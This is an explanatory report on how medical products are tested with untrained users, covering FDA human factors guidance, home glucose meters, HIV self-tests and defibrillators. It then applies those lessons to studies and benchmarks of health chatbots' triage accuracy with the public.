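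None of these documents applies to a chatbot that is not a medical device, but its developer can still use the table. Suppose a company offers the same symptom-advice model in two versions. Doctors use one during consultations, with the patient present and the medical record open, while members of the public use the other alone on a phone. The patient in this example has had a severe headache since last night and takes a blood thinner, which raises the possibility of bleeding in the brain.

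| User task | Possible error and its result | Critical for clinicians? | Critical for the public? | First control to try in the public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to ask the chatbot | Asks it instead of calling for help, so treatment starts late | No, the patient is already in care | Yes | Show the emergency number as soon as a message mentions a danger sign |
| State a relevant illness or medicine | Leaves out the blood thinner, so the answer understates the danger | No, the doctor has the record and makes the decision | Yes | Ask about medicines before giving any advice |
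| Read to the end of the answer | Stops before the line saying that a stiff neck needs hospital care | No, the doctor examines the neck anyway | Yes | Put urgent advice first |
| Understand how urgent the advice is | Takes "prompt assessment" to mean some time next week | No, the doctor knows the term | Yes | Name a place and a time: "go to an emergency department now" |
| Notice an error | Believes a wrong answer that ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner | Yes | Yes | Check every suggested drug against an interaction database |
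| Act on urgent advice | Decides to wait and see | Yes | Yes | Offer a button that calls an ambulance |

Four of the six tasks become critical only in the public version, although both versions use the same model. In the first four rows, a doctor who makes the mistake can still reach the right decision another way, but a patient at home has only the conversation. Members of the public also often leave out a key fact when they use such tools.

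The last two tasks are critical in both versions, but the developer has different ways to handle them in each. A hospital can teach its doctors to check every drug suggestion and review cases in which they did not. In the public version, the software has to do the check itself.

The "no" entries depend on the setting as much as on the doctor's training. A nurse using the clinician version on a telephone advice line cannot examine the patient's neck, so reading to the end of the answer becomes critical for her too. The entry for stating an illness or medicine is also debatable. FDA's definition covers any task that "would or could" cause serious harm, and a doctor who forgets to mention the blood thinner could still follow the chatbot's advice. Marking the task as non-critical assumes that the doctor will probably remember the drug later, which makes the judgement depend on probability again.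 A cautious developer would mark it as critical in both versions, leaving three tasks that are critical only for the public.

The clinician version also has critical tasks that the public version lacks, such as checking that the open record belongs to the right patient, so a developer can't produce the public table just by adding rows to the professional one.

All the controls in the last column are design changes or protective measures. The company could also add a sentence telling people to read the whole answer and mention all their medicines, but instructions are the weakest kind of control. Moving the urgent advice to the top takes almost no work and helps people who never read instructions.

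### Does the method fit a chatbot?

Under the EU's device rules, a manufacturer first defines the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then works out the risks and controls. This process assumes that the device performs a specific task. A glucose meter, for example, has seven steps and shows a number. A chatbot has no fixed list of tasks, and it may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the process therefore fails for language models, because the first definition can easily be incomplete. The paper proposes that developers start instead from what the system can do in general, then work out its possible uses and the risks of each.

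Although the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited, a developer can avoid much of the problem by defining critical tasks by their consequences, which keeps the list short. The developer would list the outcomes that must not happen, such as a person with an emergency staying at home, and work back to the user actions that could lead to each one. Device makers already use this method, called fault tree analysis. Whatever the illness, a person who wrongly stays at home has usually done one of a few things: consulted the chatbot instead of calling for help, left out the decisive fact, missed or misunderstood the warning, believed a wrong answer, or understood the advice and waited.

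A general chatbot would need a separate tree for each kind of serious harm. Someone who asks about a lease could miss a court deadline and lose their home, and someone who asks about a fuse box could electrocute themselves. The method also covers only the outcomes the team thinks of. FDA acknowledges this limit for ordinary devices, and it is more serious for a product that people keep finding new uses for. However, a developer that can lawfully study its users' conversations can see what people ask and where they stop replying, while the manufacturer of a glucose meter mostly has to wait for complaints.

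Testing is harder when a product's output varies. A company can test whether people understand a printed warning because every buyer gets the same one. A chatbot may put the urgent advice in its first line for one user and in its ninth for another, and if the second user stops reading too soon, the layout of the answer is partly to blame. One remedy is a separate program that detects danger signs and displays an emergency message with fixed wording and position, which the company could test much as it would a label. The company would still have to measure how often the program misses a danger sign, but that rate is easier to estimate than a rate of human error because the software can be run on thousands of sample conversations.

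Model updates also make the method harder to apply to chatbots. In FDA's example, the maker of the gut-lesion detector improved its algorithm and needed only a short summary because the screen stayed the same. In a chatbot, the model writes what appears on the screen, and FDA's 2016 definition of the user interface includes all the information that a device transmits. An update that makes the answers longer or moves the warnings therefore changes the interface. A developer that followed the method would have to go through the table again with each new model, even if the chat window looked the same.

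## How is a product tested on untrained users, and what does a pass show?

A risk table lists the errors a team has thought of and the controls it hopes will work. To find out whether the controls work, the manufacturer has to watch people like its future users use the finished product. This last check before release is the *summative usability test*, which FDA calls human factors validation testing and describes in detail in its 2016 guidance.

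### How the test works

Participants get the final version of the product, with the packaging, instructions and screens that buyers will get. They carry out every critical task, including rare ones if a mistake could cause grave enough harm. The manufacturer decides in advance what counts as success in each task. If dim light, alarms or interruptions could affect how people use the product, the test room should have them.

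The moderator avoids influencing how participants use the product. During development, researchers often ask people to think aloud, but FDA does not accept this in the final test because people don't behave that way in ordinary use. The instructions are within reach if real users would have them, but nobody tells participants to read them. If the product comes with a telephone helpline, participants may call it, but the helpline assistant must not be in the room or guide them through the tasks. Each participant testing an over-the-counter defibrillator gets one attempt, because a bystander at a real collapse won't have practiced.

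Test participants must get the same training as real users, which means no training if most buyers will get none. If real users take a course, participants take it too, but some time must pass before the test because people forget what they learn. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but in other cases the gap should be a day or more.

Observers record use errors and close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it causes harm. Researchers then ask open, neutral questions to test knowledge that behaviour doesn't show, such as which illnesses rule out using the device. They also interview participants about any difficulties, but these opinions only supplement the observations. FDA points out that a person can make several errors without noticing and have no complaints about the product.

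The FDA asks for at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks, or if their characteristics would probably change how they use the product, as with health professionals and lay users. Within each group, participants should reflect the real range of users. A test of a diabetes device, for example, should take account of people with poor eyesight or numb fingers, because diabetes can cause both. The manufacturer's own employees may not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users.

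A company that followed these rules for the headache chatbot in the previous section would test it on at least 15 doctors and at least 15 members of the public. It would have to write the scenario carefully. If the moderator gives participants a sheet that lists a severe headache, a stiff neck and a blood thinner, most of them will type in all three. The test then doesn't measure whether they would have realised on their own that the medicine is worth mentioning, which is one of the critical tasks.

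### Why a promised fix does not count

Suppose 4 of the 15 lay users stop reading before the line that tells them to go to hospital, and the company wants to put that line in bold and release the product. FDA does not accept a promise of better instructions or extra training unless the company has new test data showing that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The failed test covered only the old version, and users may overlook the bold line too, or read it and skip something else. FDA also rejects a promise to correct a harmful design flaw in the next version of the product.

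The guidance includes an invented example of how to handle errors found in testing properly. Three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In the interviews they explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error or reports confusion. The manufacturer can limit such a retest to the parts of the product that the change affects.

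Some errors persist whatever the manufacturer does. In another of FDA's examples, several participants don't disinfect a finger before pricking it for a glucose test. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept this residual risk because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter does much more good than harm. For a serious error, the manufacturer can use this argument only after showing that it cannot practically reduce the risk any further.

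### What can 15 people show?

If a fraction *p* of users make an error, the chance that at least one of *n* test participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming participants behave independently. With 15 participants, the chance is 79% for an error that one user in ten makes, but only 14% for an error that one in a hundred makes.

The same formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible when none of the 15 people makes the error. At 95% confidence, this is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of all 15 avoiding it. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05 gives about 18%.

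| Participants | Chance of seeing an error that 1 in 10 make | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Highest plausible rate if nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 350 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 30% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

A product with a million users could therefore pass the test with no errors even if 180,000 of them would make one. Failures are much more informative. If just 1 of the 15 participants makes a serious error, the true rate is very probably above 0.34%, or about 3,400 users in a million.

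FDA recommends 15 people partly because of a 2003 study by Faulkner, who recorded the problems that 60 people had with a piece of software and then drew smaller samples from that group. On average, samples of 5 people found 86% of the known problems, samples of 15 found 97%, and samples of 30 found only slightly more, at 99%.

The 97% doesn't contradict the 14% in the table, because the two figures describe different things. Faulkner could count only problems that at least one of the 60 people had run into. A problem that affects one user in a thousand would have had about a 6% chance of appearing among them, so most such problems were never counted. Samples of 15 are good at finding common problems, which usually point to a fault in the design.

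The test is meant to find faults in the product. FDA describes it as mainly qualitative and does not use it to measure how often an error occurs or to set a numerical pass mark. The agency also warns that formulas that assume every user is equally likely to make an error do not fit real users. If 5% of users read poorly and all of them misunderstand a warning, there is a 46% chance that a random group of 15 includes none of them and the test misses the fault. Deliberately recruiting people who read poorly solves this problem and costs less than testing hundreds of people at random.

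Some faults are even harder to spot in a chatbot because its answers vary. A sentence that misleads half of its readers but appears in only one answer in twenty would mislead somebody in about 32% of such tests. The developer could show every participant the same difficult answers to test how well people understand them, and separately measure how often the model produces them.

### Home glucose meters

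Regulators ask for larger studies when they need to know an error rate. FDA's *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use*, issued in 2020, recommends testing a home glucose meter on at least 350 people, at least 10% of whom have never used one. Participants prick their own fingers and work from the draft instructions, which should be written at an eighth-grade reading level or below. Nobody trains, prompts or helps them, and they can't watch each other. A technician then takes another drop of blood from each person, and the meter's reading is compared with an accurate laboratory measurement of that drop.

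At least 95% of the lay users' readings should be within 15% of the laboratory's value, and 99% within 20%. With 350 people, a meter can therefore pass with three readings outside the 20% limit, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.2%. FDA asks the manufacturer to investigate each of these readings and explain why it would not endanger users "when billions of tests are performed".

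Few volunteers arrive with dangerously low blood sugar, and the study needs only ten natural samples below 80 mg/dL. Manufacturers also test at least 50 prepared samples in a separate study, which they can run in a laboratory, with a professional collecting the blood if necessary. Much of the evidence about the most dangerous readings therefore comes from tests without lay users. The agency also concedes that most studies take place in idealised conditions and may overestimate a meter's accuracy.

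For years FDA asked for the same kinds of evidence for hospital and home blood glucose meters, but it now has separate guidance for each because their use raises different problems. Home users vary widely in age, eyesight, dexterity and training, and their test strips may be stored and handled more roughly. Hospital patients may be so ill that their condition distorts the reading. At a webinar on an earlier version of the two documents, FDA (2016) said people had complained for years that meters were not adequately evaluated for the way hospitals used them. A meter that works well at home may therefore be unsafe for intensive care patients.

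Hospital meters also need 350 patient samples for each type of sample, according to BioWorld, so the number is not specific to lay users. The home study differs mainly in having the person who will use the meter do the whole test.

### An HIV test moves from the clinic to the home

Staff without laboratory training are a middle group between laboratory technicians and patients at home, and US law provides for them separately. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) regulate laboratories that test human samples, but waive most requirements for tests simple enough for these staff to run. To get a waiver, a manufacturer usually compares results from these staff with results from trained operators or a reliable laboratory method.

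FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) follows the INSTI HIV test through all three kinds of user. The test detects antibodies to the virus in a drop of blood from the finger. Trained staff used it first, then untrained staff in clinics under a CLIA waiver, and in October 2025 the agency approved a version for people to use on themselves. Its chemistry is almost the same, but the manufacturer removed a pipette, so the user lets the blood fall straight into a bottle. The manufacturer also added illustrated instructions, a video and a helpline.

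| Who did the test | Infected people with a valid result | Infections missed | Share detected, lower end of 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 1,097 | 2 | 99.3% |
| Untrained clinic staff (patients already known to have HIV) | 483 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Lay users under observation | 23 | 0 | 85.7% |
| Lay users alone in a room | 10 | 0 | 69.2% |

The lay users missed no infections, but the evidence about them is by far the weakest. The observed study enrolled 1,593 people, but only an infected person can get a false negative, the most dangerous result, and the comparison included just 23 infected people. A large study can provide little evidence about a dangerous error if few participants could make it. The same would be true of a chatbot trial with thousands of participants, only a handful of whom had an emergency.

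The comparison in the last two rows is also limited. A trained operator retested each lay user with the professional version of the same product, so the studies show that lay users got the results a professional would have got, but they would not reveal an infection that both versions missed.

Most of the errors the observers saw were in the step the manufacturer had simplified. Forty-two people in the observed study got an invalid result and one more got no result, a failure rate of 2.7%. In 21 cases there was too little blood, and in 16 the participant had smeared or scraped the finger on the bottle. At that failure rate, a test on 15 people would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any failure. One of the six sites produced 36 of the 42 invalid results, so even the larger study gives only a rough idea of the rate elsewhere. Of the 452 people who filled in a questionnaire,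 98.6% found the test easy.

Researchers also showed 495 participants five prepared devices and asked what each result meant. Participants read a clear positive correctly 94.9% of the time and a weak positive 90.0% of the time. They had the most trouble with an invalid test that had a dot where HIV would normally be indicated, which 10.7% misread. All five scores met the acceptance criteria, but at these rates one in ten people with a weak positive would misunderstand it.

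After the study, the manufacturer revised the instructions and the video to prevent problems with the blood drop, but it did not test the new versions separately. FDA approved the product anyway and required a study after release, with annual reports on helpline questions and comments. This is more lenient than the human factors guidance from a different centre within FDA. The leniency is defensible here because most of the failures are visible to the user. If the test has not worked, a control dot fails to appear, and the user can try again or go to a clinic. A chatbot's answer has no equivalent check, so a user who has left out a decisive fact gets no sign that anything is wrong.

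### OraQuick: the cost of untrained hands

OraQuick, an earlier HIV test that uses a mouth swab, detected fewer infections when lay users ran it. With trained staff, it detected 99.3% of infections and gave a correct negative result to 99.8% of uninfected people, according to Scientific American's *Over-the-counter OraQuick HIV test*. In the trial of the home version, where people could take the kit away and use it by themselves, it detected about 93% of infections (confidence interval 87% to 97%). The package insert gives a figure of 91.7%, according to Winslow (2012) in *In-Home HIV Test Empowers Patients*. At that rate, the test misses about one in 12 infected users, compared with one in 140 when trained staff use it.

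False positives did not increase, plausibly because a careless swab can collect too few antibodies but cannot add any. FDA expected only one false positive in every 5,000 tests of uninfected people. Lay users' mistakes may not explain the whole drop in sensitivity, because people who do not yet know they have HIV are more likely to have caught it recently, and antibody tests often miss recent infections.

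Before the approval, FDA staff used the least favourable figures in the confidence interval to estimate how many infections the test would miss. According to the HIV magazine POZ, the estimate was one false negative for every six true positives, or about 7,000 a year. The equivalent for the professional test was one in 62. The staff weighed these missed infections against the "considerable personal and public health value" of reaching infected people who would otherwise not be tested.

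FDA approved the home test in 2012, and the manufacturer set up a 24-hour helpline. A test that finds 11 of every 12 infections is a large improvement for people who would never have gone to a clinic, but it is worse than the clinic's test for people who would have gone. A false negative could lead someone in the second group to delay treatment or infect a partner. The agency could weigh the benefit to the first group against the harm to the second only because the manufacturer had measured how the test performed when untrained people used it. An AI developer that publishes results only from doctors using its system leaves its performance with untrained users unknown.

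### Schoolchildren with a defibrillator

When a product is designed well, untrained users can perform nearly as well as professionals. In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, Gundry and colleagues (1999) had 15 schoolchildren and 22 emergency medical technicians or paramedics use the same defibrillator on a mannequin in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver the shock, and the professionals took 67. Everyone in both groups placed the pads acceptably and stayed clear of the mannequin during the shock.

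If the chance of survival falls by about 10% with each minute of delay, as the House Committee on Commerce reported, the extra 23 seconds would lower it by about 4%. The gap would presumably have been much larger with a manual defibrillator, because none of the children could have read the heart rhythm.

Because the study tested only 15 children, up to 18% of such children might still place the pads badly or touch the patient. Using the machine on a mannequin in a quiet room is also easier than using it on a dying person, and the study didn't test whether a child would think to fetch the machine. But the result is still strong evidence for the design, because complete beginners succeeded on their first attempt.

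### Heart software for the public

US regulators already require tests on lay users for one kind of software that interprets medical data. The software is an app that checks electrocardiograms recorded by a watch for signs of an irregular heart rhythm. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) put these apps in the middle of three risk classes, subject to *special controls*, which are requirements written for one type of device. RegDataLab's *QDA* lists recent clearances for Samsung, WHOOP and Withings.

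Under the special controls, the manufacturer must test the software in the conditions in which people will use it. The tests must show that users can get a good enough recording, and measure how well the algorithm detects abnormal rhythms. Usability tests must also show that people can operate the app correctly after reading only the labelling, interpret the result, and understand when to seek medical care. An accurate algorithm is therefore not enough for the product to reach the public. The app is also not meant to provide a diagnosis, which remains a doctor's job.

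The rule sets no pass mark for the usability tests and no minimum number of participants. Manufacturers can still test understanding quite thoroughly, because an app of this kind has few possible results and researchers can show all of them to every participant, as they did with the five prepared HIV tests. A developer could apply the same requirement to a symptom chatbot by sampling its answers to serious and trivial cases and asking lay people, after each answer, what they would do next and how soon.

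Some people who answer correctly will still act differently when they are ill. A man with chest pain may know that a normal reading on his watch does not rule out a heart attack, and still take it as a reason to go back to bed. FDA's guidance recommends testing in actual use when a simulation can't reproduce the conditions that matter. Its example is a home dialysis machine, which people may handle differently in a conference room. A usability test can't be planned around a real heart attack, so the manufacturer has to look for this error in the records of what users do after the product is released.

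## What happens in trials when the public uses AI for health questions?

Trials can catch some of these errors before release if researchers let lay people use an AI system and check what they conclude. In a UK trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

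The interaction between the user and the model failed in more than half of the cases. People may have described the scenario badly, the model may have answered before it had the most important fact, or people may have misread or ignored a good answer. Developers need to know which of these happened, because a better model would do little for a user who stops reading after the first line. Each of the other trials isolates one part of the problem.

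### When people only read the answer

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) themselves entered the symptoms into ChatGPT and Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, so participants couldn't leave anything out. In March 2024 they recruited 600 people in Germany, excluding medical professionals, and showed each of them one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. They then read advice about the case from one of the two tools and chose again.

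| Care the case needed | Correct before Ada | After Ada | Correct before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| A doctor, but not urgently | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Treatment at home | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Overall, Ada improved people's decisions and ChatGPT did not. The percentages imply that 34 more people were right after reading Ada's advice, 29 of them because they correctly decided to stay at home. In the ChatGPT group, 10 fewer people got the home cases right, which cancelled out 8 extra correct decisions on the more urgent cases. ChatGPT's advice therefore changed some decisions, mostly towards seeking more care. Unnecessary care wastes doctors' time, but it is much less dangerous than keeping a sick person at home.

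The emergency figures look encouraging for both tools, but they fit only about 22 people in each group, and neither improvement was statistically significant.

Interviews with another 24 people suggest why ChatGPT made some of them more cautious. One participant was fairly sure a case was not urgent until ChatGPT began its answer with the worst possible diagnoses. Others felt overwhelmed by the amount of information and decided to see a doctor quickly. Ada gave the likelihood of each illness as a number of people out of ten or a hundred, which participants found helpful.

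The trial tested how people use an AI's answer when the input is good. Kopka and colleagues gave ChatGPT the whole description of each case and asked directly how urgent it was. Three of them separately entered each case into Ada, a symptom checker, and used the majority result. Participants were 31 years old on average, spent about four minutes on the task and read about somebody else's symptoms. The researchers chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, so a weaker symptom checker might not have helped. The early 2024 version of ChatGPT they used is long out of date.

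### When the chatbot interviews the user

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether a chatbot does better if it leads the conversation. Their study, run by Google, was open to users of the Fitbit app in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. People described symptoms of their own, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot, all based on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash:

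- an ordinary chat, in which users decided what to mention
- an interview with fixed questions from medical training, such as where the symptom is, when it started, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse, in no more than six turns
- an interview on the same topics, in which the model could change the wording and skip irrelevant questions
- an interview in which the model chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses after every reply
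- an interview in which the model chose its own questions but gave the list only at the end

All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the ordinary chat. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. The two versions based on standard medical questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two in which the model chose its questions, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, interviewing raised accuracy by 27.57%. This puts the ordinary chat at about 59% if the gain is relative, or 47% if it is in percentage points. Ordinary chats did not always end with a list of diagnoses, which may explain some of the gap.

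This is the best evidence so far that the design of the conversation matters, because people were randomly assigned to versions that all used the same model. But the accuracy figures cover only a small share of the participants. Only 1,228 (9%) reported a usable diagnosis, either right after the chat or in a follow-up on the app two weeks later. Three family doctors assessed 517 of these cases, about 100 per version on average.

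For each case, two of the doctors read the conversation with the chatbot's diagnoses blacked out, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third doctor ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them, then checked which ones contained the reported diagnosis. The chatbot's list ranked first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance, and it contained the reported diagnosis more often than the doctors' lists. But the doctors could not question the patient, so the comparison leaves out much of what a doctor does in a consultation.

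### Who is missing from the accuracy figures

If the chatbot's false reassurance kept a participant from seeing a doctor, that participant had no diagnosis to report, so the study could not count the error. This kind of error matters most in a public release. Breda and colleagues found that people who reported a diagnosis were similar to the rest in age, weight and type of illness, but that comparison can't detect false reassurance.

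Other choices also favoured the chatbot. The researchers excluded conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words in total, and those that an AI system judged too poor to assess. This was reasonable for comparing diagnoses, but it removed the vaguest descriptions, which are the hardest part of serving the public. Some participants already had their diagnosis when they started the chat, and people who know what condition they have can describe it well. However, some reported diagnoses were probably wrong, which would make the chatbot look worse than it was.

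About 40,000 people enrolled, and roughly 26,000 of them never completed a conversation. If long interviews drive away people who are in pain or in a hurry, analyzing only completed conversations makes interviewing look better than it would be in practice.

Across all 1,228 cases, the right diagnosis was first on the list only 43% of the time. Someone with chest pain whose list includes both a strained muscle and a heart attack still has to decide whether to call an ambulance. The study did not measure whether people then went to the right place for care.

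### Advice before questions

The ordinary chat in the Fitbit study resembles the way most people use a general chatbot. Hua and colleagues examined how such chatbots respond to a vague first message. They wrote four cases in which the patient's first message sounds harmless and later ones reveal the danger. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Over the next few messages, the patient mentions having diabetes, skipping an insulin injection and breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill.

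In July 2026 the researchers sent the messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models gave the vomiting patient home-care advice without asking about long-term illnesses or medicines, so a patient who stopped there would never have mentioned the insulin.

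The researchers then repeated the test with one added instruction, which contained no facts about the four cases. It told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency, challenge unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a short summary for the patient to read to a clinician. None of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none in the earlier test.

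The instruction also prevented a misunderstanding. A 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". Without the instruction, one model took this to mean water and encouraged small sips. With it, the same model advised him against drinking alcohol and going to sleep.

However, models that asked questions first could still miss the right one. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about other medical conditions in its first reply, and none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin. In a further test, an AI system played the patient and disclosed medical facts only when asked. Before the script revealed that the patient had skipped the insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. All the models recognised the danger once they had this fact.

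These are small numbers, with one run for each combination and no human patients. The results show that a patient could get advice for the wrong illness before the chatbot had the facts it needed. They do not show that chatbots usually miss emergencies, because the final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction.

A larger benchmark, *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), had similar results. It contains 500 cases, adapted from medical conversations and questions, in which patients disclose information in stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or send the patient to urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. Instructing the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the overall scores of 10 of them. But when the right response was to ask for more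 information, only 33.5% of the answers with this instruction did so. Telling a model to be brief and useful may even encourage it to skip questions, so developers can't assume that any sensible-sounding instruction will make it question the patient. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also classified the answers, so the exact scores are less certain than the general pattern.

### A consumer tool and a professional one

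*Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than a case needs. The most widely reported under-triage rate for a consumer product comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, within days of its January 2026 launch and found that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the same benchmark on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, and found a rate of 12.5%.

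Doctors wrote the benchmark's 60 case descriptions, known as vignettes. Each had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as a lack of transport, or included a remark by a friend or relative about how serious the problem was. The product had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

The main analysis included only four vignettes that were clear emergencies. They described an asthma attack and ketoacidosis, each with and without test results and other measurements. Each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 64 answers in total, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them (51.6%). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta, it under-triaged none. The 51.6% rate therefore mostly reflects one kind of asthma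 attack and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

The difference of 33 errors to 8 is large, but it doesn't show that professional tools are safer, because different companies built the two products and researchers tested them at different times. Both tools also recommended too much care for minor problems at similar rates, in 68.0% of home-care cases for OpenEvidence and 64.8% for ChatGPT Health.

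A comparison within OpenEvidence is more useful for release decisions. It under-triaged no emergencies when the vignettes included clinical measurements, but 25% when they contained only symptoms and history. Doctors usually have some of those measurements, while patients at home often have none. If the company opened the tool to everyone, the same software would get more of the messages it handles worst. The evidence is thin because it comes from the same two illnesses, but one would expect a product built for experts to do worse without the input experts provide.

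Measurements did not help ChatGPT Health in the same way. It under-triaged 46.9% of emergencies without them and 56.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. One of its asthma answers mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but played it down.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the kind of safeguard described earlier, a fixed emergency message that appears when software detects danger. ChatGPT Health's banner with a crisis line number appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one case, it appeared in all 16 variants when the patient described only the thoughts and symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results.

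### How much depends on the format of the answer?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the benchmark's question format accounts for much of the 51.6%. Under that format, the product may not ask for more information and must choose a letter, whereas a chatbot normally replies in prose. The researchers gave six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one variant of each original vignette and changed the format. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes.

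| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters only | 21% |

An earlier version of the paper used cases the researchers had created themselves and claimed that natural conversation "rescues" triage. When they used the original vignettes instead, prose produced more under-triage in emergencies, and they withdrew the general claim.

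The scoring explains part of this. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage was scored as category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, but the scale has no letter for that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this appropriate, and doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department immediately.

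The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues weakens the headline finding but does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. They did not test the product, which was unavailable in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in the basic variant, and 33 of 64 answers across all the variants were under-triaged. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Still, if details such as a friend's reassuring remark changed some of the answers, that is a fault in itself, because patients routinely include such details.

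The prose answers also require more of the user. Across all 60 vignettes, the advice in about 60% of these answers depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as a glucose reading. A doctor can easily follow such a plan, but a frightened patient may have no meter, may not know what ketones are, or may stop reading at "get seen today". Nobody in these studies showed the answers to lay people and asked what they would do.

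Neither benchmark included real users, for good reasons. To measure the effect of a friend's remark, researchers have to keep the rest of the message identical, which people typing their own messages wouldn't do. It would also be unethical to let somebody with ketoacidosis chat with an experimental system before getting help. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to do worse, because they under-report symptoms and misapply advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real users can answer follow-up questions, which might improve the advice. Both effects are plausible, and a benchmark without users can't show which is larger.

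### Is it the person, the model or the interface?

The studies differ in how much they left to lay people, so their results are not rival estimates of one error rate.

| Study | Did lay people describe the symptoms? | Did lay people make the final judgement? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK trial | Yes, from a written scenario | Yes | Whether they identified the condition |
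| Kopka and colleagues | No | Yes, about someone else's case | Whether they chose the right level of care |
| Breda and colleagues | Yes, their own | No | Whether the AI's list included the reported diagnosis |
| Hua and colleagues | No | No | Whether the AI asked before advising |
| ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence benchmarks | No | No | Whether the AI chose the right level of care |

None of these studies followed people from their own symptoms, described in their own words, to a decision that researchers could compare with what was actually wrong. Evidence on where the loss occurs therefore has to come from several studies that each cover only part of that process.

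The model's medical knowledge seems to be the smallest part of the problem. Models did very well in the UK trial when they received the scenarios directly, and those that Hua and colleagues tested recognised the danger once they had the decisive fact. Breda and colleagues also gave the Fitbit conversations to newer Gemini models, which produced only slightly better diagnoses. A stronger model can't recover a fact that the user never typed, though it might ask better questions. The researchers couldn't test this on conversations that had already happened.

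Poor input probably accounts for much more. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the UK trial largely to participants leaving out or misrepresenting information. In their own tests, Gemini's five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 91.5% of neatly written cases. With real users, the figure was about 75% when the chatbot interviewed them and 47% or 59% when it didn't, depending on how one interprets the reported gain. By these figures, interviewing recovered between half and three-fifths of the loss. This estimate is crude because the written cases involved different illnesses and had more reliable diagnoses, but it suggests that developers can recover a substantial part of the loss without a new model.

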